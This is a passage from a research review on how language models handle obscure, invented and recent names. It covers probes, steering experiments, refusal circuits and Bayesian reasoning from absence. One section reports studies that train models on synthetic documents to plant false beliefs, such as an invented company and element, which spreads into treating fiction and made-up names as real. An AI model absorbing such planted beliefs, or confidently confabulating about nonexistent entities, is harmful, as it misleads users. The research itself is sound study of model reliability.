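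Michael Jordan's name, by contrast, activated features for known entities and known answers, which suppressed the "can't answer" group and let Claude reply "Basketball". When the researchers activated the known-answer features for Michael Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features for Michael Jordan, Claude sometimes produced words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

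In this account, a model declines unless something about the name is familiar, so it doesn't need to detect that a name is invented or obscure. Invented, recent and obscure names could then all produce the same reply even if the model detects nothing they have in common.

The account is incomplete, and other parts of the model probably contribute. Activating the "unfamiliar name" features wasn't enough to make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan, and most of the successful interventions pushed features far beyond their normal activity.

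### Why half-familiar names lead to invention

If recognising a name switches off a model's tendency to decline, the model can answer wrongly when it recognises the name but can't recall the fact the user wants. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of their co-authors, Claude declined to name a paper.

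Several features that had been active for Michael Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. They were apparently strong enough to suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude then gave a plausible title based on what it had learned about Karpathy's work. When the researchers strongly suppressed the recognition features, Claude eventually declined to answer. For Batson, none of the known-answer features were active, and activating them made Claude invent a paper.

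A model can recognize a name without knowing the particular fact the user wants. It may therefore be most likely to invent facts about moderately well-known names, because it can answer questions about very famous people and often declines questions about complete unknowns. The risk could also be high for invented names made from familiar parts, but Lindsey and colleagues give no example of this.

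The model's activations later in the prompt do carry some information about whether it lacks the fact. In an older chat model, Gemma 2B, Ferrando and colleagues found a latent at the end of the question that separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same latent was active on phrases such as "remains under investigation" and "was not disclosed". The researchers excluded questions that the model declined to answer, so all the wrong answers came from cases where this signal hadn't stopped the model from answering.

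### Detecting an invented name without refusing

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, report a larger gap between detecting that something is invented and declining to answer. They gave the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about invented things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000, but the model still made up answers to about 70% of questions about invented things.

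The perfect score depends partly on the researchers' choice of clearly invented names. They could separate these from real names with 83% accuracy using only the size of each name's initial list of numbers, before any layer had processed it, so some of the signal must come from the spelling. One attention head also separated common real entities from obscure ones, with an AUROC of 0.993, so these detectors seem to measure how familiar a name is rather than whether the thing it names exists.

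Detection is less accurate in realistic text. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes probes trained to flag unsupported names, dates and citations as a model writes them. The probe for Llama 3.3 70B reached an AUROC of 0.87, or 0.90 when small additions to the model were trained as well. Another model labelled the entities using web search, and a human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. Entities counted as hallucinated if the search found too little information about them, so some of these may be real but obscure.

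Galeone and colleagues then compared the direction that detects an invented name with the direction that produces a refusal, building both from lists of words. The first points towards cautious openers such as "Unfortunately" and away from confident ones such as "Paris". The second points towards words such as "cannot" and away from those such as "Yes". The cosine between the two directions is 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees.

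Across four models the cosine was always between 0.12 and 0.20, above the 0.02 or so that is typical of unrelated directions. The researchers treat this consistency as a stable property of language models, but the word lists could explain most of it. Both directions point towards "I" and away from "The", while "It" counts in favour of one and against the other. If the words' own directions were equally long and otherwise unrelated, this overlap alone would give

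cos = (1/20)(1 + 1 − 1) / √(0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.11.

The lists were the same for all four models, so we should expect similar values. When the researchers calculated a detecting direction from activations instead of words, its cosine with the refusing direction was −0.06. The cosines therefore give no evidence that detection and refusal are the same thing, but the exact figure of 0.12 means little.

The steering experiments are more informative:

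- Adding the detecting direction from activations made refusals rarer, even though it separated real and invented names perfectly.
- Adding the detecting direction from words reduced invented answers from about 70% to about 40%, with no false refusals on 50 real questions.
- Strengthening a sparse-autoencoder feature that was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones had no effect on refusals, even at 50 times its normal value.

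Turning the word-based detecting direction 15 degrees towards the refusing one seemed to help more. On a harder set, steering with the turned direction raised refusals from 40% without steering to 73% for obviously invented names, and from 13% to 60% for subtler ones such as the "Treaty of Valmora", with one false alarm among 55 real questions. But the researchers did not compare it with the original direction on this set. In their earlier trial with 20 invented names, the model refused 17 with the original direction and 18 with the turned one, so the turn may have contributed very little.

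### Why one steering experiment worked and the other mostly failed

Ferrando and colleagues could make Gemma 2 2B decline almost everything by steering one feature, while Galeone and colleagues strengthened a different feature in the same model and saw no change in refusals. The two experiments also differed in the strength and location of the steering.

Ferrando and colleagues added a direction about twice the size of the residual stream. The main steering in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* was about a fifth the size of the residual stream. It also acted on layers 20 to 25, where the model may already have retrieved most of the facts. The "unknown" latent is in layer 15, before the heads in layers 18 and 20 that retrieve attributes.

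Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the effect of steering strength on Ferrando and colleagues' latents. They first confirmed the original findings. The "known" and "unknown" latents separated 800 entities with AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.745, and strong steering with the "unknown" latent raised abstention on 400 questions from 33% to 79%.

They then set the "unknown" latent to a value near the top of its normal range, only at the name's last token. Abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Setting it to the extreme value that strong steering produces, at the same token, raised abstention by 12 points. The full steering had raised it by 46 points, but it had also acted on the tokens after the name, which may account for much of its effect.

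Che and Li also swapped the "unknown" latent's value between questions in 148 matched pairs, each with one known and one unknown name. Without the swap, the model abstained 27.7 percentage points more often on the unknown names. Giving the known names their partners' values reproduced only 12% of that difference, and the reverse swap removed 7%. Neither result was clearly different from zero.

Another test compared two names for the same thing. For example, Gemma answers more questions correctly when a game is called *Battlefield Play4Free* than when it is called "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying all the activations at the name's last token from the common-name prompt into the prompt with the less common name recovered almost the whole gain, but copying only the "known" latent's value recovered none of it. The activations at that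 token therefore contain the information that improves the answers, but this latent carries very little of it.

The best explanation is that strong steering forces the model into a state it rarely or never reaches on its own. Steering therefore shows that a direction can cause refusals, but not that it normally does. Ferrando and colleagues' result from removing the "unknown" direction throughout the model is harder to dismiss, because Che and Li changed that direction at only one token and layer. When Che and Li tested a separate direction for refusing instructions, removing it in one place lowered refusals by 5 or 6 points, compared with 45 when they removed it everywhere. Changing a direction in only one place can therefore understate its effect.

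Directions at nearly right angles can still influence the same behaviour. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) studied impossible maths and programming questions, such as the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. Across 11 models, the direction that detected an impossible question had an average cosine of 0.087 with the direction for refusing harmful requests. But in the best cases, steering along the detecting direction changed whether a model pointed out the problem 33 to 52 points more often than steering along a random direction. These questions contain no unfamiliar names, but the result shows that a small cosine doesn't rule out an effect of detection on behaviour.

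### When the push to answer wins

Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can also calculate how much each component contributes to answering or abstaining. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, did this for ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They defined a margin

Δ = z_answer − z_abstain

where z_answer is the model's highest score for a first token that begins an answer, and z_abstain is its highest score for one that begins an abstention. A positive margin means that the model is about to answer.

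Components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to outweigh them. Even when a model abstained, the margin typically kept moving towards an answer through the first 80% of the layers. On average, 27% of unanswerable questions still had a margin of zero or more at the end. Moderately strengthening the abstaining components produced more abstentions, but no amount of strengthening stopped all unsupported answers.

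Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to decline by default unless recognition overcame that, whereas these smaller models first build toward an answer, which abstention then has to overcome. The difference could come from the models' training or from the questions, since Nguyen and colleagues used open-ended puzzles and passages with missing information rather than unfamiliar names. In both accounts, a model can contain a signal against answering and still answer because other signals are stronger.

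A separate program can sometimes make better use of those signals than the model does. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the individual contributions before the model summed them. It was 12.2 points more accurate than the model's own margin at judging whether a question was answerable, and it wrongly called for abstention on 12.7% of answerable questions instead of 32%. Developers can also train the model itself to abstain, which would reduce the need for a separate program.

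## Do internal states separate obscure, invented and recent names?

A model's activations separate famous names from unfamiliar ones very well, but obscure names from invented ones much less well. Part of the difference between obscure and invented names may come from their spelling. No published study of internal states seems to have treated recent names as a separate group, so whether activations distinguish them from the other two is an open question.

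### Three groups of names in four Polish models

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) compared famous, obscure and invented names in four versions of the Polish-language model Bielik, with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters. It used 42 names of each type in each of four domains (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), 504 in total. The famous athletes included the footballer Robert Lewandowski, the obscure ones came from lower leagues, and the invented ones had plausible Polish names in the style of "Roman Lewandowicz".

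For each person, the model received the Polish equivalent of "Who is X? Answer in one sentence." Brzezinka recorded the model's activations at the last token of this question, before it had written anything. The groups were easier to separate at the last token of the name, but an unusual spelling also has its strongest effect there.

Brzezinka's idea was that a familiar name produces strong activity in a few of a layer's neurons (the individual numbers inside an MLP), while an unfamiliar name spreads the activity more widely. Two measures of this *dispersion* start from each neuron's share of the total squared activation:

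pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σ aⱼ²

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) and the entropy S are then

IPR = Σ pᵢ² and S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Suppose a layer has four neurons, with activations of 3, 1, 1 and 1. The squares are 9, 1, 1 and 1, so the first neuron's share of the total is 0.75 and each of the others has about 0.083. The IPR is 0.58 and the entropy is 0.84. Dividing 1 by the IPR gives the effective number of neurons, roughly how many account for most of the activity, which here is 1.7. If all four activations were equal, the IPR would be 0.25, the entropy 1.39 and the effective number of neurons 4. More concentrated activity therefore gives a higher IPR and a lower entropy.

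A few neurons in a layer can have enormous values whatever the text is about, so Brzezinka capped the top 1% of activations. This setting gave the best result of the four tried on the smallest model, but the best layer still reached an AUROC of at least 0.84 with each of the other three.

Neither measure needs labelled examples, but Brzezinka used labels to choose the layer and measure that worked best. Picking the best of many results makes it look better than it is. To estimate by how much, Brzezinka shuffled the labels 10,000 times and repeated the whole selection each time. The best AUROC was above about 0.71 in 5% of the shuffles, so a result should beat 0.71, rather than 0.5, to be taken seriously.

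The table gives the best dispersion result for athletes.

| Model | Famous vs invented | Famous vs obscure | Obscure vs invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 0.946 | 0.989 | 0.699 |
| Bielik 4.5B | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.741 |
| Bielik 7B | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.824 |
| Bielik 11B | 0.972 | 0.971 | 0.806 |

A trained probe did better. It scored at least 0.99 on both comparisons that involve famous athletes, and 0.82 to 0.91 when separating obscure athletes from invented ones.

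The comparison between famous and obscure athletes is the best evidence that the measures track familiarity, because all of those names are real, so quirks of invented names can't explain the result. The evidence in the last column is much weaker. The largest model's AUROC of 0.806 means that the measure ranks about one pair in five wrongly, and with so few names the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.90. The smallest model's 0.699 may be chance, because shuffled labels often produced values at least as high for groups of the same size.

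Across the four domains, obscure and invented names separated at 0.65 to 0.82. Brzezinka concludes that dispersion could be used to send unfamiliar names to a search engine, but not to decide whether a named thing exists.

### Existence, faint exposure or spelling?

A lower-league goalkeeper's existence can affect how a model responds to the name in two ways: some training text may have mentioned the goalkeeper, or real names may tend to look different from invented ones. A model that has learned a complete list, such as the chemical elements, could also detect that an invented item is missing from it, but nobody publishes a complete list of goalkeepers. The remaining explanations for the last column of the table are a few mentions in the training text and the spelling of the names.

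The results for athletes lean against faint exposure as the main reason, which would place obscure names somewhere between famous and invented ones. In three of the four models, dispersion separated famous athletes from obscure ones better than from invented ones, and in the fourth the two results were almost equal. Brzezinka also sampled five answers about each athlete and measured how much they differed in meaning. In every model, the answers varied least for famous athletes, more for invented ones and most for obscure ones. An invented name in the style of "Lewandowicz" may seem somewhat familiar because it resembles a real star's name, whereas a lower-league player's name need not resemble a famous one. These are only hints, since the best results come from different layers and most of the margins of error overlap.

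Spelling is harder to rule out. The simplest check is to count the tokens in each name. In the two smaller models, the count didn't separate obscure athletes from invented ones (AUROC 0.515). The two larger models use a different tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and there the count alone reached 0.638. Some of the rise from about 0.7 to about 0.8 in the last column may therefore reflect the change of tokenizer rather than anything larger models have learned about obscure athletes.

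Token counts are also a crude measure of spelling. A name of the usual length can still contain unusual combinations of letters, or join a first name to a surname that rarely goes with it. Galeone and colleagues could partly separate real names from obviously invented ones before any layer had processed them. Brzezinka treats 0.70 to 0.82 as an upper limit on what spelling and plausibility contribute to the headline result for famous against invented athletes. Spelling could account for all of these figures, so they are less reassuring for someone who wants to know whether an unfamiliar name is real.

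### Familiar names without the facts

A familiar name doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Brzezinka had another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, check each model's five answers about each of 42 famous athletes. The 1.5-billion-parameter model got all five right for none of the athletes. The three larger models did so for 2, 10 and 19, from smallest to largest. When the check forgave omissions and cut-off answers, the four counts rose to 6, 16, 24 and 33.

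Many of the errors were honours the athlete had never won, such as a world championship for Lewandowski. Dispersion did little to catch these errors. Among famous athletes, it was inconsistent at best in separating the ones a model got right from the ones it got wrong, and Brzezinka found no measure that did so reliably.

The models also almost never declined to answer. Their 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented ones, included two refusals and one hedge. Both refusals came from the largest model, one for an obscure athlete and the other for an invented one. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but it didn't prevent them. Given the same questions, Google's Gemma-4-12B refused all five times for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the invented ones and 7 of the famous ones. Other models also differ widely. *Beyond Questions*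 found that GPT-5.4 made up facts about 22 of 100 nonexistent entities, while Llama 4 Scout made up facts about 91 of them.

### Does the signal rise with popularity?

Comparing stars with invented people is easy, but it leaves out everyone in between. Brzezinka's second study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, therefore used 1,200 real entities, 300 from each of the same four domains. It divided them into ten equal groups by their Polish Wikipedia page views over 12 months and added 240 invented names with similar token counts. The twelve models came from four families: Bielik, PLLuM (whose developers trained existing models further on Polish text), and the multilingual Gemma-4 and Qwen3.

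Brzezinka trained a probe to separate popular names from invented ones, then checked whether its scores for real names rose with page views. The measure was Spearman's ρ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows results for the largest model in each family. The last column is for a version of the probe trained on other names from the same collection.

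| Model | Link between score and popularity (ρ) | Correct answers, most-viewed tenth | Real vs invented (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.57 | 68% | 0.934 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.28 | 43% | 0.903 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 0.09 | 25% of those it didn't refuse | 0.871 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.11 | 16% | 0.859 |

In Bielik 11B, the score rose through the whole range of popularity, and the share of correct answers rose with it, from 6% in the least-viewed tenth to 68% in the most-viewed. Model size alone doesn't explain the link between score and popularity, since their correlation (ρ) stayed close to zero in Qwen3 from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The link apparently comes from training on text about Polish people and places. After further training on Polish text, ρ rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in a PLLuM model based on Mistral NeMo, and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another based on Llama 3.1 8B.

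The Qwen3 14B result is more informative about existence. The model had very little knowledge of even the most popular entities, and the probe's scores hardly depended on popularity, yet the probe still separated real names from invented ones at 0.859. If the probe measured how often a name appeared in the training data, popular names should have scored well above the rest. Any exposure at all may be enough to produce a high score. Every real entity in the collection has a Polish Wikipedia article, so even the least popular tenth is better documented than a website like icourse.club. But the probe could also have learned what real Polish names look like.

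Brzezinka tested that possibility with classifiers that were given only the names, with no information about the people or places. The best classifier, which used short sequences of letters, scored 0.786 at separating real from invented names. The probe beat it by 0.15 in Bielik 11B but by only 0.07 in Qwen3 14B, so most of the apparent recognition in Qwen3 may reflect how closely a name resembles a typical Polish one.

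Spelling clues depend on who invents the names, so a probe that has learned the habits of one name-generating program could do much worse in practice, on names that users make up or misspell.

### Steering refusals in Gemma-4

Only Gemma-4 12B refused often enough for Brzezinka to test whether familiarity can affect refusals. The experiment used the athletes from the first study. Subtracting the average activations for obscure and invented athletes from the average for famous ones gave a familiarity direction d at layer 30. While the model wrote its answers, Brzezinka added

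α × (‖h‖ / √3840) × d

to every token's activations at that layer. Here ‖h‖ is the length of the activation list h, 3,840 is how many numbers it contains, d has length 1 and α sets the strength.

Without steering, the model refused to describe 24% of the famous athletes, 81% of the obscure ones and 64% of the invented ones. When steered towards "familiar" (α = 8), it refused none of them and wrote fluent biographies of people who don't exist. When steered in the opposite direction (α = −24), it refused to describe every famous athlete. Steering in random directions with the same magnitude never produced a refusal and often made the output nonsensical.

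These pushes were about 13% and 39% of the length of the activations, far smaller than those Ferrando and colleagues used on Gemma 2, so the objection that steering forces a model into an unnatural state is weaker here. It still applies, because Brzezinka steered every token, including those of the answer, and the model may normally use the signal differently or not at all.

The experiment also can't show whether the model treats obscure and invented names differently, because the direction came from combining the two groups. Other results suggest that something besides familiarity affects which unfamiliar names Gemma-4 refuses. Low familiarity predicted refusals well among famous athletes (AUROC 0.955) but barely did among obscure and invented ones (about 0.6). In the larger collection, Gemma-4 refused 52% to 64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3%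 of questions about real cities, which looks like a general caution about biographies.

### Asking whether something is real

Fiction has the clearest examples of familiar names that don't belong to real people. Harry Potter is more familiar than almost any living person, so a model that judged existence by familiarity alone would call him real.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, measured this by asking a model "Is X real or fictional?" and starting its answer with "It is". They then compared the probabilities of the two possible continuations. Leaving out an adjustment for their length, the score is

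P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional)).

They averaged it over seven wordings and several system prompts, the general instructions that come before a conversation. Their final list had 50 real entities (such as penicillin and Princess Diana), 49 from well-known fiction, and 47 made-up ones (such as Brindlemoor and Orrenhaus Labs).

In a sample of 40 from each group, the average score in Qwen3-14B was 91% for real entities, 6.5% for known fiction and 5.7% for made-up names. The model therefore put Harry Potter in the same category as Orrenhaus Labs, although its training data included a great deal about the first and nothing about the second. For familiar entities, it must have learned something about whether they are real that is separate from how familiar they are.

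The split is clean partly because Nutter and colleagues filtered both the wordings and the entities. They tried fifteen wordings and dropped the eight that separated real from unreal entities too poorly. Asking whether something was "written about because it exists, or written into existence" gave no separation. They also dropped five entities that Llama 3.3 70B had put on the wrong side of 50%, four of them made up.

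The score also leaves out any answer other than "real" or "fictional". If "real" has a probability of 0.02 and "fictional" 0.06, the score is 25%, although the model would have written something else 92% of the time. Probabilities this low are realistic. In Qwen3-14B, the two answers together usually had less than 5% of the probability in four of the seven wordings. When Nutter and colleagues let the models continue freely and had another model judge the replies, the results mostly agreed with the scores (correlation 0.97). But some replies said only that the name wasn't widely known, which would be the best answer for an obscure or recent name, and the score doesn't include it.

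All of the real entities were famous, so we don't know how the models would have classified a lower-league goalkeeper. They may have labelled Orrenhaus Labs fictional only because the name was unfamiliar to them, in which case they would have labelled the goalkeeper fictional too.

### How training on false facts changes the answer

Researchers sometimes train a model on synthetic documents to make it believe something false, usually to study how it then behaves. Nutter and colleagues used documents that treat an invented company, Nexus Research, and its AI system PRISM-4 as real. Training the finished chat model on these documents made it believe in the company, but also raised Qwen3-14B's average score for unrelated made-up names from 5.7% to 60% and for known fiction from 6.5% to 53%. The estimated chance that Harry Potter is real rose from 1% to 55%. The average score for real entities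 stayed at about 91%. Nutter and colleagues call the rise in scores for made-up names and fiction *reality drift*.

Training the base model on the documents and adding the resulting weight changes to the chat model reduced the damage. The made-up names then averaged 23%.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, found a similar effect after training on a single false fact. They trained 25 versions of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about a different false fact. Their test paired each unreal entity with a real one of the same type, such as the invented element vantalium with rhenium. On average, the score for invented entities rose from 0.8% to 34%, while the score for known fictional entities rose only from 0.2% to 6%. Scores for real entities hardly changed.

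Known fiction also held up better in Nutter and colleagues' models, though by a smaller margin. This may be because a model labels known fiction and invented names as unreal for different reasons. Its training text says that Hogwarts comes from a novel, and documents about other subjects don't contradict that. With no training text about vantalium, "fictional" can only be a default for names that seem unfamiliar or odd, and training on many pages of confident text about unfamiliar things could weaken that default. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

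Such a default would serve real users poorly. It happens to be right about invented names, but it would also lead the model to deny that obscure and recent things exist. Weakening it would reduce those errors but increase errors about invented names.

Nutter and colleagues trained probes to tell true statements from false ones on unrelated facts, then applied them to statements that an entity exists. In the original Qwen3-14B, the probes gave these statements an average probability of being true of 76% for real entities and 45% for made-up ones, a much narrower gap than in the model's answers. After training on the false documents, the average fell to 60% for real entities and rose only to 50% for made-up ones, whereas the model's answers had changed for the made-up names but not for the real ones. So we can't assume that the answers and the probes measure the same belief.

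### Familiar and unfamiliar fiction

Brzezinka compared obscure and invented names, trying to keep familiarity about equal while existence varied. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2026) instead used only things that don't exist and varied how familiar they were. A familiar statement placed the city of Bikini Bottom, from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, in the Pacific Ocean. An unfamiliar one placed the city of Norminsk in Jamoates, both invented names.

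They tested 21 open models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Each model first judged whether ordinary true statements were true, false or neither. It then judged them again after a prompt that began with 100 fictional or invented statements. The *retraction rate* is the share of true statements that the model accepted the first time but not the second.

For cities, the median retraction rate was 27% after familiar fiction and 51% to 53% after invented statements. The corresponding rates for word meanings were 34% and 49% to 67%. A hundred sentences about invented places such as Norminsk therefore made a typical model retract about half of the true city locations it had previously accepted.

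Dies and colleagues controlled for spelling more carefully than most studies. They invented two sets of names, one that roughly matched the letter-pair frequencies of the names in their true and false statements and one that roughly matched those of the fictional names. For cities and word meanings, both sets caused more retractions than familiar fiction, so unusual letter pairs are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers couldn't inspect the training data, so they estimated familiarity from how well known the fiction is and from the probabilities the models gave to the words.

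The experiment shows that familiarity matters even when none of the things compared exist. It doesn't show that a model can label a given name as fictional or invented, because it measured the effect on other statements. When Dies and colleagues simulated the same change by retraining a probe on the models' activations, the probe stopped classifying fewer than 8% of true statements as true, so most of the disruption appeared only in the models' answers.

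### What a comparison with recent names would need

Şenol and colleagues' test questions cover fabricated entities, recent events and obscure facts, but researchers don't seem to have used such a set to compare a model's activations across all three. Ferrando and colleagues used songs released after the model's training cutoff to check a signal for unfamiliar names. The second Brzezinka study lists post-cutoff entities as a control that still needs to be run.

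The nearest attempt is *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), which compares obscure questions from before the cutoff with questions from after it. If all the older questions were easy, the ones the model got right would be nearly the same as the ones from before its cutoff, and a probe that seems to detect knowledge may only be detecting "2025" in the text. The study also trains a simple classifier on features of the question, such as its year, subject, length and keywords. Only the probe's advantage over that classifier counts as evidence about the model's internal state.

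Adding recent names to Brzezinka's three groups would also help show whether a model's internal states separate obscure names from invented ones because it has read the obscure names or because they look more like real names. A recent name looks like other real names, but the model has never read it.

| If activations reflect | Obscure vs invented | Obscure vs recent | Recent vs invented |
|---|---|---|---|
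| Faint exposure only | Differ | Differ | Same |
| The form of the name only | Differ | Same | Differ |
| Both | Differ | Differ | Differ |

For this to work, the three groups of names would have to differ only in why the model doesn't know them. They should contain the same kinds of thing, such as village festivals or minor-league players, with names of similar length and letter patterns, and the questions should have identical wording. In Brzezinka's first study, questions about cities began with "What is" and questions about people with "Who is", and a probe trained on cities scored as low as 0.64 on athletes. When the questions about cities and writers had the same wording, a probe trained on writers separated famous cities from invented ones almost perfectly.

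Names can also be mislabelled. A footballer who became famous last month may have played in a lower league for years before the cutoff, in which case the name is an obscure one that became popular, not a recent one. Counting mentions in the training text would settle such cases, so models with public training data are preferable. *PhantomBench* checks its invented names against text from 2023 and earlier, so a name coined later could pass as invented, and the names need a new web search.

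The groups should also be larger. With 42 names in each, chance can easily move the AUROC at a single layer by 0.12 in either direction, even if the researchers choose the layer in advance. With 400, the figure is about 0.04.

A version that takes more compute would avoid the matching problem. Researchers could train a small model twice on the same text, once with the few documents that mention a set of obscure names and once without them, much as Kandpal and colleagues did with documents relevant to their questions. The same names would then be obscure to one model and new to the other, so spelling couldn't explain any difference between the models.

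If a recent name has no mentions before the cutoff, the model has read nothing about it, just as it has read nothing about an invented name. With perfectly matched names and questions, no probe can then separate the two groups with an AUROC above 0.5. A probe that does better must be using something in the name or the question that suggests a date or a made-up origin, such as a year, a version number or an improbable combination of words.

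## What clues point to one cause rather than another?

When a model doesn't recognise a name, it can still use the rest of the question and its general knowledge to estimate how much people would have written about the subject. A successful national coup in 1987 would have produced a great deal of text, so a model's failure to recall one is good reason to doubt that it happened. Failure to recall a village councillor from 1987 is very weak evidence that the person didn't exist, because almost nothing would have been written about them.

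### When silence is evidence

Arguing that a claim is false because nobody has proved it is a textbook fallacy. But people often reason well from silence, and the title of a chapter by the philosopher Sanford Goldberg is a good summary of how they do it: *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, discuss Goldberg's five conditions for such reasoning to be reliable. In simplified form, they are:

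- There is a source that the person relies on for this kind of news.
- The source covers this kind of news reliably.
- Enough time has passed for it to find out and report.
- It has reported nothing.
- A report would have reached the person.

A language model's source is its training text. That text was collected before recent names appeared, and it usually doesn't cover obscure ones. Even if the text mentions a name a few times, the model may not learn it.

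Pedersen and Kallestrup agree with another philosopher, Axel Gelfert, that news also has to spread beyond the people who first had it. Users of the visa site tuixue.online rarely wrote its name down, so a model's failure to recognize the name was not evidence that the site didn't exist.

Sometimes a model has direct evidence against a name, beyond not recognizing it. For example, James Buchanan followed Franklin Pierce as US president in 1857, so nobody else can have held the office between them. Most unknown names don't contradict anything the model has learned, so it has to judge whether it would have learned the name if it were real.

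Mazor (2025), in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, argues that people can't infer that something is absent without a simplified picture of how their own minds work. Mazor's example is a shopper looking for a durian, a fruit with a very strong smell. The shopper smells nothing, then sniffs a mandarin to check that their nose is working. This gives them no new information about the shop, but makes them surer it has no durians.

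### How people decide that they don't know

In *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, Gentner and Collins (1981) asked someone whether he had ever shaken hands with Richard Nixon. He was sure he hadn't, because he would have remembered it.

In their first experiment, 14 students read short scenarios and rated how likely an event was, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). In one scenario, someone had seen an oriole and a starling, and the students judged whether this person had ever seen a robin. Some versions added that the person didn't remember seeing one. This lowered the average rating from 2.39 to −0.97 for memorable things such as robins, but only from 0.12 to −0.59 for less memorable ones such as wrens. When the person didn't remember, the average was also lower if they were an expert on the subject (−1.46) than if they were a novice (−0.10).

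The students were judging fictional characters, so the experiment shows what people believe about memory rather than how they examine their own. Still, a model would need to consider the same two factors the students did: how much attention the thing would have attracted and how well the model knows the field.

In 1981, Sam Glucksberg and Michael McCloskey published a study of how people decide that they don't know something. *The Rumsfeld Effect* (Hampton, Aina and colleagues, 2012) summarises it. The two researchers proposed that people first search their memory for anything relevant, and evaluate it only if they find something. People asked at the time whether Margaret Thatcher used an electric toothbrush could say "don't know" immediately because nothing relevant came to mind. If they were asked whether Kiev was in Ukraine, they might remember a few relevant facts and need time to realise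 that these didn't settle the question. In the experiment, people took longer to say "don't know" after receiving relevant facts that didn't answer the question.

How fast people say "don't know" seems to depend on how familiar the question feels. Klin, Guzmán and Levine (1997), in *Knowing That You Don't Know*, asked people about stories they had read. In some conditions, readers said "don't know" faster when the story had left something out than when it had stated that the answer was unknown, and their speed was related to the question's familiarity.

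Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, proposes that people judge whether they know an answer by trying to retrieve it and noticing how much comes to mind and how easily, whether or not it is correct. The paper's three experiments challenge the idea that people have an index of what they know, like the list of files on a disk. In Koriat's account, someone trying to name the tiny principality between France and Spain may feel strongly that they know it because fragments of "Liechtenstein" come to mind, although the answer is Andorra. Language models may work differently, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's wrong answer about Andrej Karpathy's papers looks like a similar mistake.

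People can also tell, to some extent, why they can't answer. *Ecological validity of don't remember and don't know* asked participants about news events and had them label each question they couldn't answer "don't remember" or "don't know". They later answered the "don't remember" questions correctly more often than the "don't know" ones, and older adults made the distinction better than younger ones. But both labels describe the person's memory, so neither can distinguish an event the person never heard about from one that never happened.

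### Bayes' rule for the three causes

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each cause once the model has failed to recognise a name. It starts from *priors*, the probabilities before taking that failure into account. Let I, R and O be the priors that the name is invented, recent, or real and older than the cutoff. Let u be the chance that the model fails to recognise a real, older name of this kind. The model has learned nothing about invented or recent names, so suppose that it never recognises either. Then

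P(invented) = I / (I + R + uO)

P(recent) = R / (I + R + uO)

P(obscure) = uO / (I + R + uO)

The numbers in this table are illustrative, not measurements.

| Name | I | R | O | u | Invented | Recent | Obscure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National coup, dated before the cutoff | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Village councillor from before the cutoff | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 |
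| National coup, no date | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.001 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.01 |

The probability that the dated coup is invented is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.001 × 0.95), or about 0.98. The councillor has the same prior probability of being invented, but the model would also fail to recognise nearly all real councillors, so the probability stays at about 0.05.

The model doesn't recognise the name of the coup with no date, so it can practically rule out an older event. But it can't tell from this alone whether the coup is recent or invented, because a recent coup was twice as likely as an invented one before the model failed to recognise the name and is still twice as likely afterwards.

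Only other clues can change that ratio. A model can include a clue by multiplying each prior by the chance of seeing the clue if that cause is right. For example, if a certain odd kind of name is four times as common among invented coups as among real ones, and the coup with no date has such a name, the probability that it is invented rises from 0.33 to about 0.66. The clues have to be independent for this to work, so a year in a name and the same year elsewhere in the question should usually count only once.

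People's judgements can resemble this calculation. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* reports two experiments on how people decide whether something that hasn't occurred is still possible or never happens. Participants' answers were consistent with a simple Bayesian model, in which an absence is more informative when people had less reason to expect that absence.

### Dates and numbers

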